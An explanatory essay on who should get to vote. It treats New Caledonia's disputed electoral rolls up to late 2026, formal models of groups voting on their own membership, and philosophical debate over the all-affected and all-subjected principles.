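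The independence parties boycotted the third vote because the authorities refused to postpone it for a period of Kanak mourning after the worst of the Covid epidemic, according to Mediapart's *New Caledonia political opponents agree state within state deal*. The vote for independence fell from about 71,500 to 2,700. Some 75,700 people voted against independence, more than had ever voted for it, so it might have lost even without the boycott. But support had grown between the first two votes, and a normal campaign might have increased it again. As in Massachusetts in 1895, the boycott makes it hard to tell what the absent voters wanted. Loyalists can point to three defeats for independence, while the independence parties called for another vote. Alber (2024) describes the third referendum as inconclusive.

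Meanwhile, the Congress was elected on the frozen provincial roll, and independence parties held a majority there from 2019, according to the Lowy Institute's *France tries again to rewrite New Caledonia's voter rolls*. Yet the referendum electorate twice voted to stay French. The different rolls explain only part of this contrast, because the Accord also gave votes unequal weight. The provisional roll of June 2026, reported in Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026), had about 4,000 voters per seat in the Southern Province, where most loyalists live, compared with 2,900 in the North and 3,200 in the Loyalty Islands, where most people are Kanak.

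### What judges made of "the people concerned"

At the time of the November 1998 vote on the Accord, most of the 21 complainants in the *Gillot* case had lived in New Caledonia for less than ten years, and two had been born there but had spent time away. The complainants considered themselves as concerned with the territory's future as anyone else. The French government replied that a vote on self-determination should consult people with strong ties to the territory, and that it had merely adopted the criteria chosen by the local parties.

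The UN Human Rights Committee sided with France. It found the criteria objective because they were based on ties such as birth, family and length of residence, not on ethnic origin. It considered the restrictions reasonable as long as France applied them only to votes in a self-determination process. It also found them proportionate because the complainants could still vote in general elections, and observed that 20 of the 21 complainants would qualify for the final referendum if they stayed.

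Length of residence is a sensible measure of someone's ties to a place, but the Committee expressly declined to define the "peoples" who have a right to self-determination. This let it find that the roll suited the purpose of the vote without deciding whose self-determination the vote was for, the question the two sides dispute. France rejected one answer, telling the Committee that a vote open only to Kanaks would have been unacceptable discrimination.

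Bruno Py, a law lecturer whose post required him to live in New Caledonia, was refused registration for the 1999 provincial elections because he had not lived there for ten years. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights noted that he was subject to the laws of New Caledonia's Congress, which could carry up to ten years in prison, and that ten years' residence amounted to two full terms of the Congress. It said the rule therefore "might appear disproportionate", which is close to the reasoning behind the all-subjected principle. The court still upheld the rule because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. It reasoned that the rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict and was part of a transitional system.

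They supported this conclusion by quoting the Committee's view that the residence periods were not excessive. But the Committee had been discussing referendums on self-determination, and Py wanted to help elect a legislature. The argument from transition also weakens the longer the transition lasts, though the French Constitutional Council still upheld the frozen roll again in September 2025 (RNZ, 2025).

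### From the riots to the end of 2026

In 2024 the French government tried to open the provincial electoral roll to everyone with more than ten years' residence. Lawmakers adopted its constitutional bill in May, and riots broke out. Fourteen people died and the damage exceeded two billion euros, according to AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The change never took effect.

The bill would not have changed the referendum roll, but as Canayer points out, provincial voters elect people who take part in the talks on the territory's status. Those talks may produce a new electorate, so the provincial roll can influence who votes in later decisions, including decisions about the roll itself.

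All the main parties returned to negotiations in 2025, and in July their representatives signed a text at Bougival, near Paris. It proposed a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic, with its own nationality, and a new provincial electorate. Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) stresses that the signatories had agreed only to promote the draft to their supporters at home. The FLNKS rejected it and boycotted a meeting in Paris in January 2026 that produced a supplement. According to the Sénat, the government's bill would have put the agreement to the restricted referendum electorate, so even under this plan not every resident could have voted on it. No such vote took place, because the National Assembly rejected the bill on 2 April by 190 to 107, on a motion from Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy from New Caledonia.

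With provincial elections due by 28 June, the parties managed a smaller change. A new law added 10,575 people born in the territory to the provincial roll, but not the spouses whom the prime minister had also wanted to include. Of those added, 4,145 had customary status, the separate civil status of Kanaks. The frozen roll was supposed to protect Kanaks' votes, but it had shut several thousand of them out of provincial elections, even though their status entitled them to vote on independence.

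The change satisfied neither side. Sonia Backès, a loyalist leader, called it "democratically unacceptable" because so many residents remained excluded, while the FLNKS said the electoral rules were "not negotiable" (Decloitre, 2026, *New Caledonia provincial elections set for June*). The general roll had 218,680 voters in April and the provincial roll about 192,500 in June, so the provincial elections still excluded roughly one registered voter in eight.

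Talks had not resumed by late November 2026. The overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, told Tjibaou that she had no mandate to organise a break with France, according to DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou*. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported that she said she would respect the local parties' wish not to negotiate before the French president's term ended, but proposed further changes to the law governing the territory. The same month, the Southern Province advertised for new residents in the Paris metro, and the territory's government considered tax exemptions for wealthy retirees who moved there. There was an economic case for attracting newcomers, since New Caledonia had lost 7,000 inhabitants since 2019. All five pro-independence members of the government nevertheless opposed the exemptions.

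### Who negotiated for whom

Negotiating who may vote has an advantage over putting the question to a vote, which would need its own electorate and so raise the boundary problem again. In a negotiation, each party can refuse to sign. The independence parties lost the 2018 referendum but still took part in the 2020 one. They had less reason to call the electorate unfair because they had helped design it. The first defeat was also easier to accept because they knew the Accord allowed further referendums.

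But somebody must decide who takes part in the negotiations. The *Gillot* complainants alleged that the FLNKS and the RPCR had struck a bargain that favoured Kanaks and Caldoches over everyone else. The French government called the same parties representative of the local population. The complaint is partly convincing, since people from Wallis and Futuna made up about 9 per cent of the inhabitants and no party of their own signed the Accord. (By 2026 they had one, Éveil océanien, which sided with neither camp and hoped to have the deciding votes in the Congress.) The complaint explains the RPCR's motives less convincingly. Recent arrivals from France would probably have voted against independence, so a loyalist party that agreed to exclude them gave up likely votes for its own side.

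The Accord also went to a vote in November 1998, and 72 per cent approved it. The vote excluded 7.67 per cent of registered voters, including the complainants. Even if all of them had voted no, the Accord would have passed at any turnout above about a fifth, so their exclusion did not decide the result. The rule that excluded them came from a 1988 law, which voters throughout France had approved in a referendum. Many supporters of independence would deny that French voters had any right to decide who belongs to New Caledonia, but they could accept the rule because their own leaders had agreed to it.

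The agreement began to fail once there were no more referendums to wait for. The Accord provided only that the parties would meet to consider the situation after a third vote against independence. By then, the loyalists wanted to keep the territory French and the independence parties wanted to keep the provincial roll frozen. Either side could do without a new agreement, and might lose what it had by accepting a poor one. The FLNKS had also changed since 1998. More radical groups joined it after the riots and two of its founding parties left, according to Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), so it could no longer speak for the whole independence movement.

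France could change the electoral roll without local consent, and in 2024 it tried to. This undermined the negotiations, because refusing to sign protects a party only if nobody can impose the change anyway. The excluded residents had some influence over France's decision, since they could vote for the French parliament, though not for New Caledonia's Congress.

The parties came closest to agreement over people born in the territory. Canayer notes that even opponents of adding them to the provincial roll had accepted them on the referendum roll in 2017. Both sides can recognise birth there as a tie to the territory, and France cannot create that tie by sending more adults. But when the Congress gave its opinion on adding them to the provincial roll in May 2026, only 25 of its 54 members voted in favour, with 14 against and 13 abstaining. None of the people who would be added had been able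 to vote for those members.

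## Mathematical models of groups that vote on their own membership

New Caledonia's parties fought over the provincial roll partly because the people on it would influence who votes later. Economists have studied the same worry in simplified models of groups, where they can work out exactly what members who look ahead will do. In most of these models, members care only about the company, policies or money that each possible membership would bring them, and have no moral view about who should belong.

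### Turning away a friend

In *Voting for voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998) model a society with a few founders, a fixed list of candidates and a known number of periods. At the start of each period, each member may vote for any number of candidates, and a candidate needs only one vote to be admitted. Members never leave. In the simplest version, each member regards everyone else as a friend or an enemy, and a friend's friend may be an enemy. Each period, a friend's presence adds 1 to a member's payoff and an enemy's subtracts very slightly more than 1.

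Since one vote is enough, a member can admit a friend without allies, and if the society lasted for only one period she would admit all her friends. If it lasts for two, she may vote against a friend in the first period because of how that friend would vote in the second. Suppose a lone founder likes Ann, who likes three people he dislikes. If he admits Ann at once, he enjoys her company for two periods, but in the second period she brings in her three friends, and he ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. If he waits until the second period, Ann arrives too late to vote, and he gets 1.

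This caution can break down when there are several founders. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, the first founder has one friend among the candidates, the second has two and the third has four. The first two would rather wait, because their friends would bring in too many enemies. The third gains by admitting his four friends immediately, although they will bring in three people he dislikes. Two of those three are enemies the second founder's friends would have brought in anyway. Admitting his friends now adds only one more enemy, so he admits them too. The first founder then has no reason left to wait. The founders end up with payoffs of −14, −10 and −2, leaving out what they think of each other. If they had all waited until the second period, their payoffs would have been −5, −3 and 1.

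Members could enforce an agreement to wait by threatening to admit every candidate if anyone breaks it. Barberà and colleagues doubt that people would always believe this threat, because carrying it out would wreck the society it was meant to protect.

A founder may even vote to admit an enemy. In a four-period example, he likes five people, each of whom likes one newcomer whom the founder dislikes. The newcomers all like a woman named Dora, but they would normally put off admitting her because she would bring in Ed, whom they dislike. If the founder admits Ed, his own enemy, at the start, the newcomers have no reason to wait. His five friends dislike Dora, so they now admit the newcomers only in the last period, too late for them to vote. The founder ends up with a utility of about 11. He would have had 4 if he had admitted only his friends at once, and 10 if he had made them wait one period.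 The result is fragile, because his friends prefer to hold back only by the tiny amount by which the harm from an enemy exceeds the benefit from a friend.

### Clubs that get stuck

Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs* (first circulated in 1999), ranks everyone by seniority instead of modelling friends and enemies. He assumes that a club of size 10 always consists of the ten most senior people. Each period, the members decide by majority vote how large the club will be in the next. His crucial assumption is that junior people always gain more from a larger club, or lose less from it, than senior people do. His example is the European Union's eastward expansion. Countries further east would join later, and they also have more reason to want the Union to extend eastward, because they would like to be nearer its centre.

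Under this assumption, a club never cycles between sizes. When a club votes to shrink, the members who prefer the smaller size are the most senior ones. Shrinking removes only junior members, so those senior members then make up an even larger share of the club and can defeat a proposal to grow again. Roberts also proves that the club always reaches a size at which it stays, and that each vote goes the way the member of middle seniority, the median voter, wants.

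What the median voter wants depends on how much she cares about the future, which is measured by her discount factor, d. She multiplies a benefit by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each period she has to wait for it, so a high d means she is patient.

In a scaled-up version of Roberts's main example, a club changes size in multiples of ten and now has 130 members. Its median voter prefers 120, but the median voter of a club of 120 would cut it to 100, where it would stay. Her loss in each period is the square of the club's distance from 120, measured in tens of members. If she keeps the club at 130, she loses 1 every period. If she cuts it to 120, she loses nothing for one period and then 4 in every later one. Growing is worse than staying at 130, because a club of 140 would go on to 150. She therefore keeps the club at 130 whenever her discount factor d is at least 1/4, even though she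 thinks it is too large, because the next median voter would cut it too far.

Roberts finds such traps in ordinary clubs. If members share the cost of a facility such as a sports ground, the median voter always wants more people to share it with, but the club can stop growing because she fears what a larger membership would later decide. In a trade union that earns more per head when it is smaller, the median voter would like to expel everyone junior to her. She would then be the most junior member left, and the next vote would expel her. If she cares little enough about being expelled later, the union keeps halving until it nears a size where it stops shrinking. If she cares a lot, a union about twice that size can last, because the members just above the junior ones fear being expelled next.

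One solution Roberts suggests is to admit people without giving them a vote. He expects existing members to tend to prefer this when a club can't charge for entry, because they get the benefits of a larger club without adding new voters. Luxembourg similarly doesn't let its foreign residents vote in national elections.

### Reforms that lead too far

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) generalised this kind of reasoning in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, a society is in one of several states. The state determines what everyone gets and which coalitions are strong enough to move the society to another state. A state is stable if a society that reaches it never leaves.

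They prove that when people are patient enough and the preferences of those with power do not form cycles, a state is stable exactly when no coalition powerful enough to change it prefers another stable state. Although this definition refers to other stable states, it is not circular, because one can start with a state that no powerful coalition wants to leave, which must be stable, and work back through the others one at a time.

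Suppose an elite can keep a monarchy or share power. It values monarchy at 2 per period, a limited franchise at 3 and full democracy at 1. The limited franchise is unstable because it would give power to a middle class that likes democracy best and would introduce it in the next period. Democracy is stable, assuming that those who hold power in it do not want to leave it. Monarchy is also stable, because the only other stable state is democracy, which the elite likes less. The elite therefore keeps the monarchy, although it would choose the limited franchise if it could prevent further reform.

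The exact result depends on the discount factor. To compare streams of benefits, one can turn each into an average per period that gives earlier periods more weight. The first period then has weight 1 − d and all later periods together have weight d. Opening up gives the elite 3 for one period and 1 ever after, which is worth

3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d.

Staying closed is worth 2 to the elite, so it refuses to open up if d is above 1/2 and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. At d = 0.9, for example, opening up is worth only 1.2. At d = 0.4, the elite gives less weight to what follows, so opening up is worth 2.2 and it accepts.

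The middle class could promise to leave the franchise alone, but once it had power it would have no reason to keep the promise. A delay that the elite could rely on would help. If democracy came after k periods instead of one, opening up would be worth 3 − 2dᵏ. With d = 0.9, the elite would agree to a delay of seven periods but not six. A veto over further changes would work even better, since the limited franchise could then last and be worth the full 3.

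The monarchy in this example is stable but not self-supporting. In a vote between monarchy and a permanent limited franchise, the elite, who are the only voters under monarchy, would choose the limited franchise. So a group's refusal to admit anyone else is poor evidence that it thinks the present electorate is right, because it may only fear whom the enlarged electorate would admit next.

### Voting on how many votes to require

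Vetoes and special majorities make some changes harder than others, but a group can also vote on these rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) keep the electorate fixed and ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under the rule itself. A rule in their model is the number of votes needed to change the status quo. It is self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes to replace it under that rule.

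California's rule for approving school bonds was a real example of an unstable rule. Barberà and Jackson recount that a bond needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 a proposition to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

In the model, members choose a rule before they know what they will be voting on. Each knows only the probability that she will favour change, and she wants the rule most likely to give her the outcome she prefers. Members who usually favour change therefore prefer lower voting thresholds than cautious members do.

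Sometimes no rule survives. One example is a committee of five in which three members each have a 2/3 chance of favouring any given change, a fourth has a 1/2 chance and a fifth has a 1/3 chance, all independently. The calculation gives the following results.

| Votes needed for change | A rule that would replace it | Members who prefer the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | all five |
| 2 | 3 | the fourth and fifth |
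| 3 | 2 | the three reformers |
| 4 | 3 | everyone except the fifth |
| 5 | 4 | all five |

Requiring two votes instead of three matters only if exactly two members want a change. In that case, each reformer has about a 51 per cent chance of being one of the two, so all three reformers narrowly prefer the lower threshold, and their three votes are enough to adopt it. But the other two members can then use the lower threshold to restore the old one, and the committee can alternate between the two rules forever.

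Barberà and Jackson propose a separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule, and they prove that every society has at least one self-stable constitution of this type. If the committee requires four votes to amend its rule, majority rule lasts, because only three members want to lower the threshold. But a committee that began by requiring two votes would also keep its rule, because only two members want to raise it. The amendment rule stops the alternation, but which voting rule lasts depends on where the committee started. They add that even the familiar combination of half for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments is not self-stable in some societies.

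### Who is a J?

Another kind of model starts from people's opinions about who belongs. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein model a population in which everyone lists the people they consider Js. The letter recalls the dispute in Israel over who is a Jew, but it can stand for any group. A rule then combines the lists into one. Kasher and Rubinstein set out conditions, or axioms, that such a rule should meet, and ask which rules meet them all.

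A simple version of Kasher and Rubinstein's first result uses four axioms. Whether someone is a J should depend only on what people think about her (independence). People in matching positions should get the same result (symmetry). Extra support should never make anyone lose her membership (monotonicity). Finally, if at least one person considers herself a J, somebody must be a J, and if at least one person considers herself not to be one, somebody must not be. Kasher and Rubinstein call this last axiom liberalism.

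The only rule that meets all four conditions lets everyone decide for herself. Suppose that each person lists only herself. Everyone is in the same position, so either all are Js or none are, and liberalism excludes "none". A person's own claim is therefore enough even if nobody else agrees with her, and by monotonicity it is still enough if others do. Now suppose that each person lists everyone except herself. By the same reasoning nobody is a J, so a person who does not claim membership stays out even if everyone else would include her. By independence, both conclusions hold whatever people think about the rest of the population.

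The second result applies when everyone agrees that there is at least one J and at least one non-J, and the final list must respect this. The rule must also satisfy independence and accept any unanimous opinion about a person. With three or more people, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's list always becomes the group's. For example, if three people each list only themselves, majority voting fails because nobody gets a majority and there are no Js, and self-identification fails because everyone is a J.

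Dov Samet and David Schmeidler studied rules ranging from self-identification to majority voting in *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (2003). Under their consent rules, a person who claims membership gets it if at least s people, including herself, support the claim. A person who declines membership stays out if at least t people, including herself, agree. Setting s and t to 1 gives self-identification, and setting both to 5 in a population of nine gives majority voting. Samet and Schmeidler prove that the consent rules are exactly the rules that satisfy independence, monotonicity and symmetry.

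The sum of the two numbers, s + t, must be no more than the population size plus 2. Suppose ten people broke this limit by using s = 8 and t = 6. If a woman declines membership and four others agree with her, only five of the six people needed to exclude her have agreed, so she is a member against her will. If she changes her mind and claims membership, only six of the eight people needed to admit her support her, so she is excluded.

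Independence also excludes the natural rule that someone belongs if most members say so. Under that rule, whether someone belongs would depend partly on opinions about other people, because those opinions would affect whose opinions count. The rule may also have no unique answer. In the earlier example of 100 people who may admit 50 others, it would be satisfied whether the 50 were in or out. The axioms avoid this circularity by letting everyone in the population, member or not, judge each person, but somebody still has to decide who is in the population. Kasher and Rubinstein's liberalism is also a moral position, and a supporter of New Caledonian independence would be unlikely to accept that settlers belong to the colonised people because they say so.

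### What stability leaves out

In the monarchy example, the monarchy's stability did not depend on how the rest of the population fared. A patient elite would refuse reform even if monarchy lowered the peasants' payoff by 1,000 per period instead of 1. Barberà and colleagues likewise treat candidates as players only once they have entered the society, because they have no votes until then.

Roberts asks whether the outcomes are good, but in a separate part of his paper and with extra assumptions. If the median voter gains as much as the average member, majority voting picks the option with the greatest total welfare for existing members. If people outside the club count too, he also has to assume that the club can charge newcomers everything that joining is worth to them. So we have to decide whose welfare to add up before we can say whether a vote had the best result. Barberà and Jackson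 leave such questions aside, writing that "our goal is not to say which constitutions are better than others".

The models of stability also take people's preferences, or the probabilities behind them, as given. This is reasonable for a trade union voting on its size, but less so for a group whose members disagree about who has moral status, since they may change their minds for good reasons. A Swiss man who voted for women's suffrage in 1971 because he had come to think women's exclusion unjust would appear in such a model only as a man whose payoffs had changed.

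The elite's low opinion of democracy could change in the same way. It might come from a belief that ordinary people make bad decisions, which evidence could correct, or from a fear of losing land, which compensation could relieve. If evidence or compensation raised the value the elite places on democracy from 1 to 2.5, opening up would be worth 3 − d/2. This is above 2 for every discount factor, so the elite would accept the reform. The model gives the same prediction whether evidence or compensation caused the change.

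## Goodin's proposal to give a vote to everyone who might be affected

In the economists' models, outsiders have no say until the members of a group admit them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin would give many of them a vote from the start. "Until we have an electorate we cannot have an election," he wrote in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The first electorate can't be chosen by a vote, so it has to be based on a principle. Goodin chose the all-affected principle, but argued that its most natural version cannot determine who belongs to that electorate.

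### From actual effects to possible ones

Who a decision actually affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. Goodin concludes that nobody can choose the voters based on a decision's actual effects, because those effects are not settled until after the vote.

Suppose a village of 100 adults votes on building a flood bank. The bank would keep the village meadow dry but flood the fields of 50 farmers across the river. Sixty villagers want the bank, while the other forty and all the farmers oppose it. If only the villagers vote, the bank wins by 60 to 40 and the farmers' fields flood, so the farmers should have had a vote. If the farmers vote too, the bank loses by 90 to 60 and their fields stay as they were. The decision then has not actually affected them, so they should not have had a vote, and this electorate also turns out to be wrong.

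When the vote is about whether to benefit outsiders rather than harm them, both electorates are right. Suppose sixty villagers oppose paying to repair the farmers' road and forty support it. If the village votes alone, it refuses and nothing changes for the farmers, so it was correct to leave them out. If the fifty farmers also vote, the repair wins by 90 to 60 and benefits them, so it was correct to include them. The principle therefore cannot help the village choose between the two electorates.

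Probable effects would not help much either, because the chance that the bank wins also depends on who votes. Goodin therefore turns to possible effects. The farmers should vote because the village might build the bank, and this is true whatever the result.

Arrhenius's example of a nuclear plant shows the appeal of giving a vote to everyone who might be affected. Sweden built the Barsebäck plant on its south coast, with all of Copenhagen within 40 kilometres. Swedes elected the parliament that controlled where the plant stood, how it was maintained and when it closed. Danes would have suffered most of the harm from a serious accident, but they had hardly any democratic influence over these decisions. If only actual effects counted, their claim to a say would have depended on whether an accident ever happened.

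### How the electorate grows

The village now has some money to spend. The electorate depends on what it is willing to consider spending it on.

| What the village may consider | Who joins the electorate | Adults with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| A bench or a flower bed for the green | The villagers | 100 |
| A flood bank | The 50 farmers across the river | 150 |
| An extra bus to the nearest town | 850 people who live along the route | 1,000 |
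| Any use of the money, including a gift to a charity that buys mosquito nets | Everyone who might receive a net | Many millions |

The village will almost certainly never discuss mosquito nets, but leaving them off the agenda is also a decision. If only villagers make that decision, they can keep everyone else out of the electorate by considering only benches and flower beds. Goodin therefore includes everyone the group could affect under any agenda it might adopt. A state with an army and a foreign-aid budget could affect almost anyone, so his argument leads towards a worldwide electorate for nearly every public decision.

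Arrhenius would not extend the vote this far. As he argued against Miller, the farmers have something at stake whenever the flood bank is one of the options, whichever option wins. He would include them for that reason, but not people who would have had something at stake only in a different choice. Only the villagers would therefore vote on the benches. His view also lets them shrink the electorate by shortening the list of options, unless the choice of agenda counts as a separate decision with its own stakes. In that case, the people who might have received nets have a claim to help set the agenda, though not to vote on the benches. Goodin's conclusion then holds for the choice of agenda but not for every later vote.

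Goodin accepts that worldwide voting is impracticable, and he allows substitutes. A group could keep a smaller electorate if its powers were limited so that it could not affect outsiders. Alternatively, outsiders it did affect could claim compensation under international law. A limit on the village's powers would forbid the flood bank, whereas a right to compensation would let the village build it and pay for the ruined crops. Either substitute needs a court or a treaty, so someone must first decide which losses count. A rule against harming outsiders also does nothing for people who might have received a net.

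Goodin's chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) relies less on remote possibilities than his 2007 argument. He argues that neighbours used to make a reasonable electorate because people who live close together usually deal with one another often, predictably and on many important matters. In a country as closed as Japan was just before Commodore Perry arrived, the laws would have affected only the people who lived there. Wars and exports of surplus crops now affect people much further away. He writes that it is an empirical question how strongly a state's laws affect these people, and that they might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. This would probably enfranchise fewer people than the 2007 argument, but it is easier to defend because it relies on observable effects.

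### What counts as an effect

The political theorist Johan Karlsson Schaffer objects that any account of who is affected must rest on a disputable theory of interests. The farmers' crops are an easy case, but someone downstream may regard the river as sacred and the bank as a desecration, even though her own land would stay dry. Whether she has an interest at stake depends on one's view of what makes a life go badly, and whether the trout have one depends on one's view of moral status. Goodin's worldwide electorate would include the woman downstream either way, but it leaves open how much her objection should count against a lost harvest.

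Supporters of the principle can answer many apparent counterexamples by varying what "a say" means. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, list six ways in which versions of the principle differ, including the kind of influence people get. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to one woman, and asked whether all five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that her interest is great enough to give her a veto, while the men may send flowers and poems, which she is free to ignore. Nozick also asked whether Thidwick, a moose in a children's story, must obey a vote of the animals living in his antlers before he crosses a lake to find more food. Arrhenius thinks this example may support the principle. If the animals understood the choice and would die if he crossed, while Thidwick would gain only greener grass, perhaps they should be able to stop him.

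Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that a vote should count for more the more its holder has at stake. If the flood bank matters ten times as much to a farmer as to a villager, the farmers would have 500 votes and the village 100. Angell and Huseby reject a rival proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total amount of voting power.

Weighting also makes a worldwide electorate look less absurd, because most people would have almost no influence over most decisions. But small weights add up. If each villager has one vote and ten million possible recipients of nets have one ten-thousandth of a vote each, the recipients together have 1,000 votes and outvote the village by ten to one. A utilitarian may think this is the right result, since a net can save a life, while someone who values local self-government will reject the principle because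 of it. They would have to agree on the weights before the vote could settle anything.

### When choosing the voters affects people

Schaffer also points out that deciding who may vote itself affects people. If the farmers may vote, the village doesn't build the bank, so they have a great deal at stake in that decision. It seems that they should help decide who may vote, and also help decide who makes that decision.

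Arrhenius answers a closely related worry with an example of three people. Two would gain one unit from option A, and the third would gain one unit from option B. If the second person votes for A and the third for B, the first person's vote decides the result, so the other two have an interest in how she votes. The three could hold another vote on how she should vote. But that vote would also lead to either A or B, with the same gains for the same people, so it should have the same electorate as the original choice. In the village, the vote on whether the farmers may vote would likewise involve the same 150 people as the vote on the bank, and so would every vote before it.

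This works as long as a vote matters to people only because of its result. Suppose ten seasonal workers rent rooms in the village. They have no stake in the vote on the bank, but they would feel insulted if the village treated them as people who don't count, so they have a stake in the vote on who may take part. The second electorate then has 160 members, and a third might be larger still.

Arrhenius rejects the idea that a regress of this kind ends naturally once it includes everyone because, as Rabinowicz points out, the electorate need not grow at each step. In the example of the villagers and farmers, the electorate stays at 150 however far back one goes.

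Real electorates do not reliably expand to include everyone either. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to many middle-class men, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that the new voters would help those still excluded. Goodin recounts that many of the new voters instead came to defend the institutions they had attacked. He also observes that existing voters lose some of their voting power whenever others get the vote.

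### Affected people and governed people

Even if everyone agreed about who is affected, it would not follow that those people should vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that people with interests at stake are usually entitled to have those interests considered, but not necessarily to take part in the decision. A hiring committee, for example, should assess every applicant fairly, but this does not entitle applicants to sit on it. Votes also do not always protect the people who get them. If 80 villagers rather than 60 wanted the flood bank, it would win by 80 to 70 even with all the farmers voting, and a right to compensation would help the farmers more than a vote.

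The political theorist Ben Saunders takes this further in *Defining the demos* (2012). He argues that democracy is about what a people does as an agent, so we should ask what the group is permitted to do rather than whom its decision affects. The village might then have no right to flood its neighbours' land, no matter who votes. This resembles Goodin's proposal to limit a group's powers, and it faces the same difficulty of deciding where the limits are.

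Miller considers the all-subjected principle a better guide to who should vote. People who must live under enforceable laws risk domination by those who make them, and a vote gives them some protection. The principle therefore explains why being governed calls for a say when merely being affected may not. Miller admits that it can be too narrow. If a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings in his street, he should be able to take part, although it cannot force him to do anything. He thinks the all-affected principle explains this case better.

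The all-subjected principle does not clearly keep the electorate within a state's borders either. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners, even those who never come near the border, and therefore need a democratic justification that includes foreigners. Goodin adds that many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. He argues that, under the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

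Miller replies that few people outside the United States know which American laws could apply to them. He thinks being subject to a law justifies a claim to vote only if the law shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. Where states' laws reach too far across their borders, he thinks states should stop making such laws and deal with cross-border crime through agreements with other states. This is a reasonable answer about counterfeiting, but it answers Abizadeh less well, because border controls shape the lives of people who want to move. Miller has argued elsewhere that such controls limit people's freedom without coercing them.

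In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties in even the best version of the all-subjected principle. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it anyway, so that being bound by a law would be one way of being affected. The proposal would accommodate Miller's residents' association, but Schaffer's question about which effects count would also apply to legal effects.

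### A people that lasts

Song agrees with Whelan that the circle cannot be broken if democracy is only a procedure, but she thinks democracy also includes political equality, which requires more than a formal right to vote. Voters need time, money and enough knowledge to see where their interests lie, and those with less money usually have less time for politics. Voters must also be willing to listen to one another and moderate their demands, which is easier among people who give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake.

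An electorate that changed with every issue would make this difficult. The 850 people along the bus route would meet the villagers once, to vote on a bus, and might never have a reason to compromise with them again. A lasting electorate also makes it clear whom each representative answers to, which is one of Song's reasons for preferring an electorate defined by the state's territory. But a Swedish electorate would leave the Danes without a vote on Barsebäck, so democracy could work well inside Sweden without resolving their complaint.

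Miller shares Song's concern for equality and solidarity, but his approach leaves more room for such cases. Besides changing who votes, one can change the territory a body's decisions cover or the issues it may decide. For instance, Sweden and Denmark could have let a joint body decide about nuclear plants near their shared waters and kept separate electorates for everything else. They would still have had to agree on how many seats each country got on that body.

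### From the boundary problem to global reform

Goodin and Abizadeh both use the boundary problem to argue for institutions that reach beyond the state. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) calls the problem a distraction from the debate over such institutions, because anyone can see that a racist electorate is unjust without first solving the boundary problem, and approving of one would discredit any proposed solution. The paper also argues that Abizadeh's position has an awkward consequence. If controlling borders without consulting foreigners denies their equality, a state that does so seems to lose the special authority that comes from making laws as equals. Its own citizens would then have no general duty to obey its laws. Some critics of closed borders might accept this, but most people would probably doubt the premise instead.

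The same article traces Goodin's conclusion to his wider moral views. Goodin has argued that special duties to fellow citizens get all their moral force from general duties to everyone. If he is right, the interests of distant people clearly belong in the calculation, but they would belong there even if there were no boundary problem. Someone who believes compatriots have a stronger claim on one another can accept every step of the argument from actual to possible effects and still object to letting foreigners outvote compatriots.

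*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises the related objection that arguments for global democracy from economic interdependence do not make clear enough what is wrong with being affected. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers a real loss, but it is hard to see why he should have a vote on where people buy their bread. The farmers have a much stronger complaint because the village would damage land they own. A theory of rights explains the difference better than the size of the loss does.

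### Valentini's several values

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that any single principle could cover all these cases. She argues that the interests of affected people often bear on how a decision should be made without settling who should make it. She sees democracy as a set of institutions, including universal suffrage and free elections, that are justified when they serve values such as equality, self-determination, peace and fundamental rights. Different values matter in different circumstances, so no general rule will always pick the right electorate, and sometimes the right arrangement will not be democratic.

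Her main example is from 2016, when she was an Italian living in Britain and could not vote in either the referendum on leaving the European Union or the American presidential election. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, since she could escape Brexit by moving back to the continent, yet being left out of the referendum troubled her more. She argues that being subject to a country's laws does not easily explain this, because both countries' laws against theft applied to her, although she was unlikely to steal in either. Her attachment to Britain does not easily explain it either, since she did not mind being unable to vote in its national elections.

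Valentini gives two reasons for the difference. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote in the referendum, whereas letting the whole world vote in American elections would be unworkable. People like her had also moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship protected their rights, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without consulting them. She answers the possible objection that they should have become British citizens by saying that many saw no need to, because they relied on that protection. She admits that the understanding is open to dispute, since every member state had the right to leave.

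The example shows how several considerations can explain a judgement that no single principle explains well. It is weaker evidence that the judgement is correct, because it begins with the feelings of someone who was left out. A supporter of Brexit might feel just as strongly that only citizens should decide whether their country belongs to a union.

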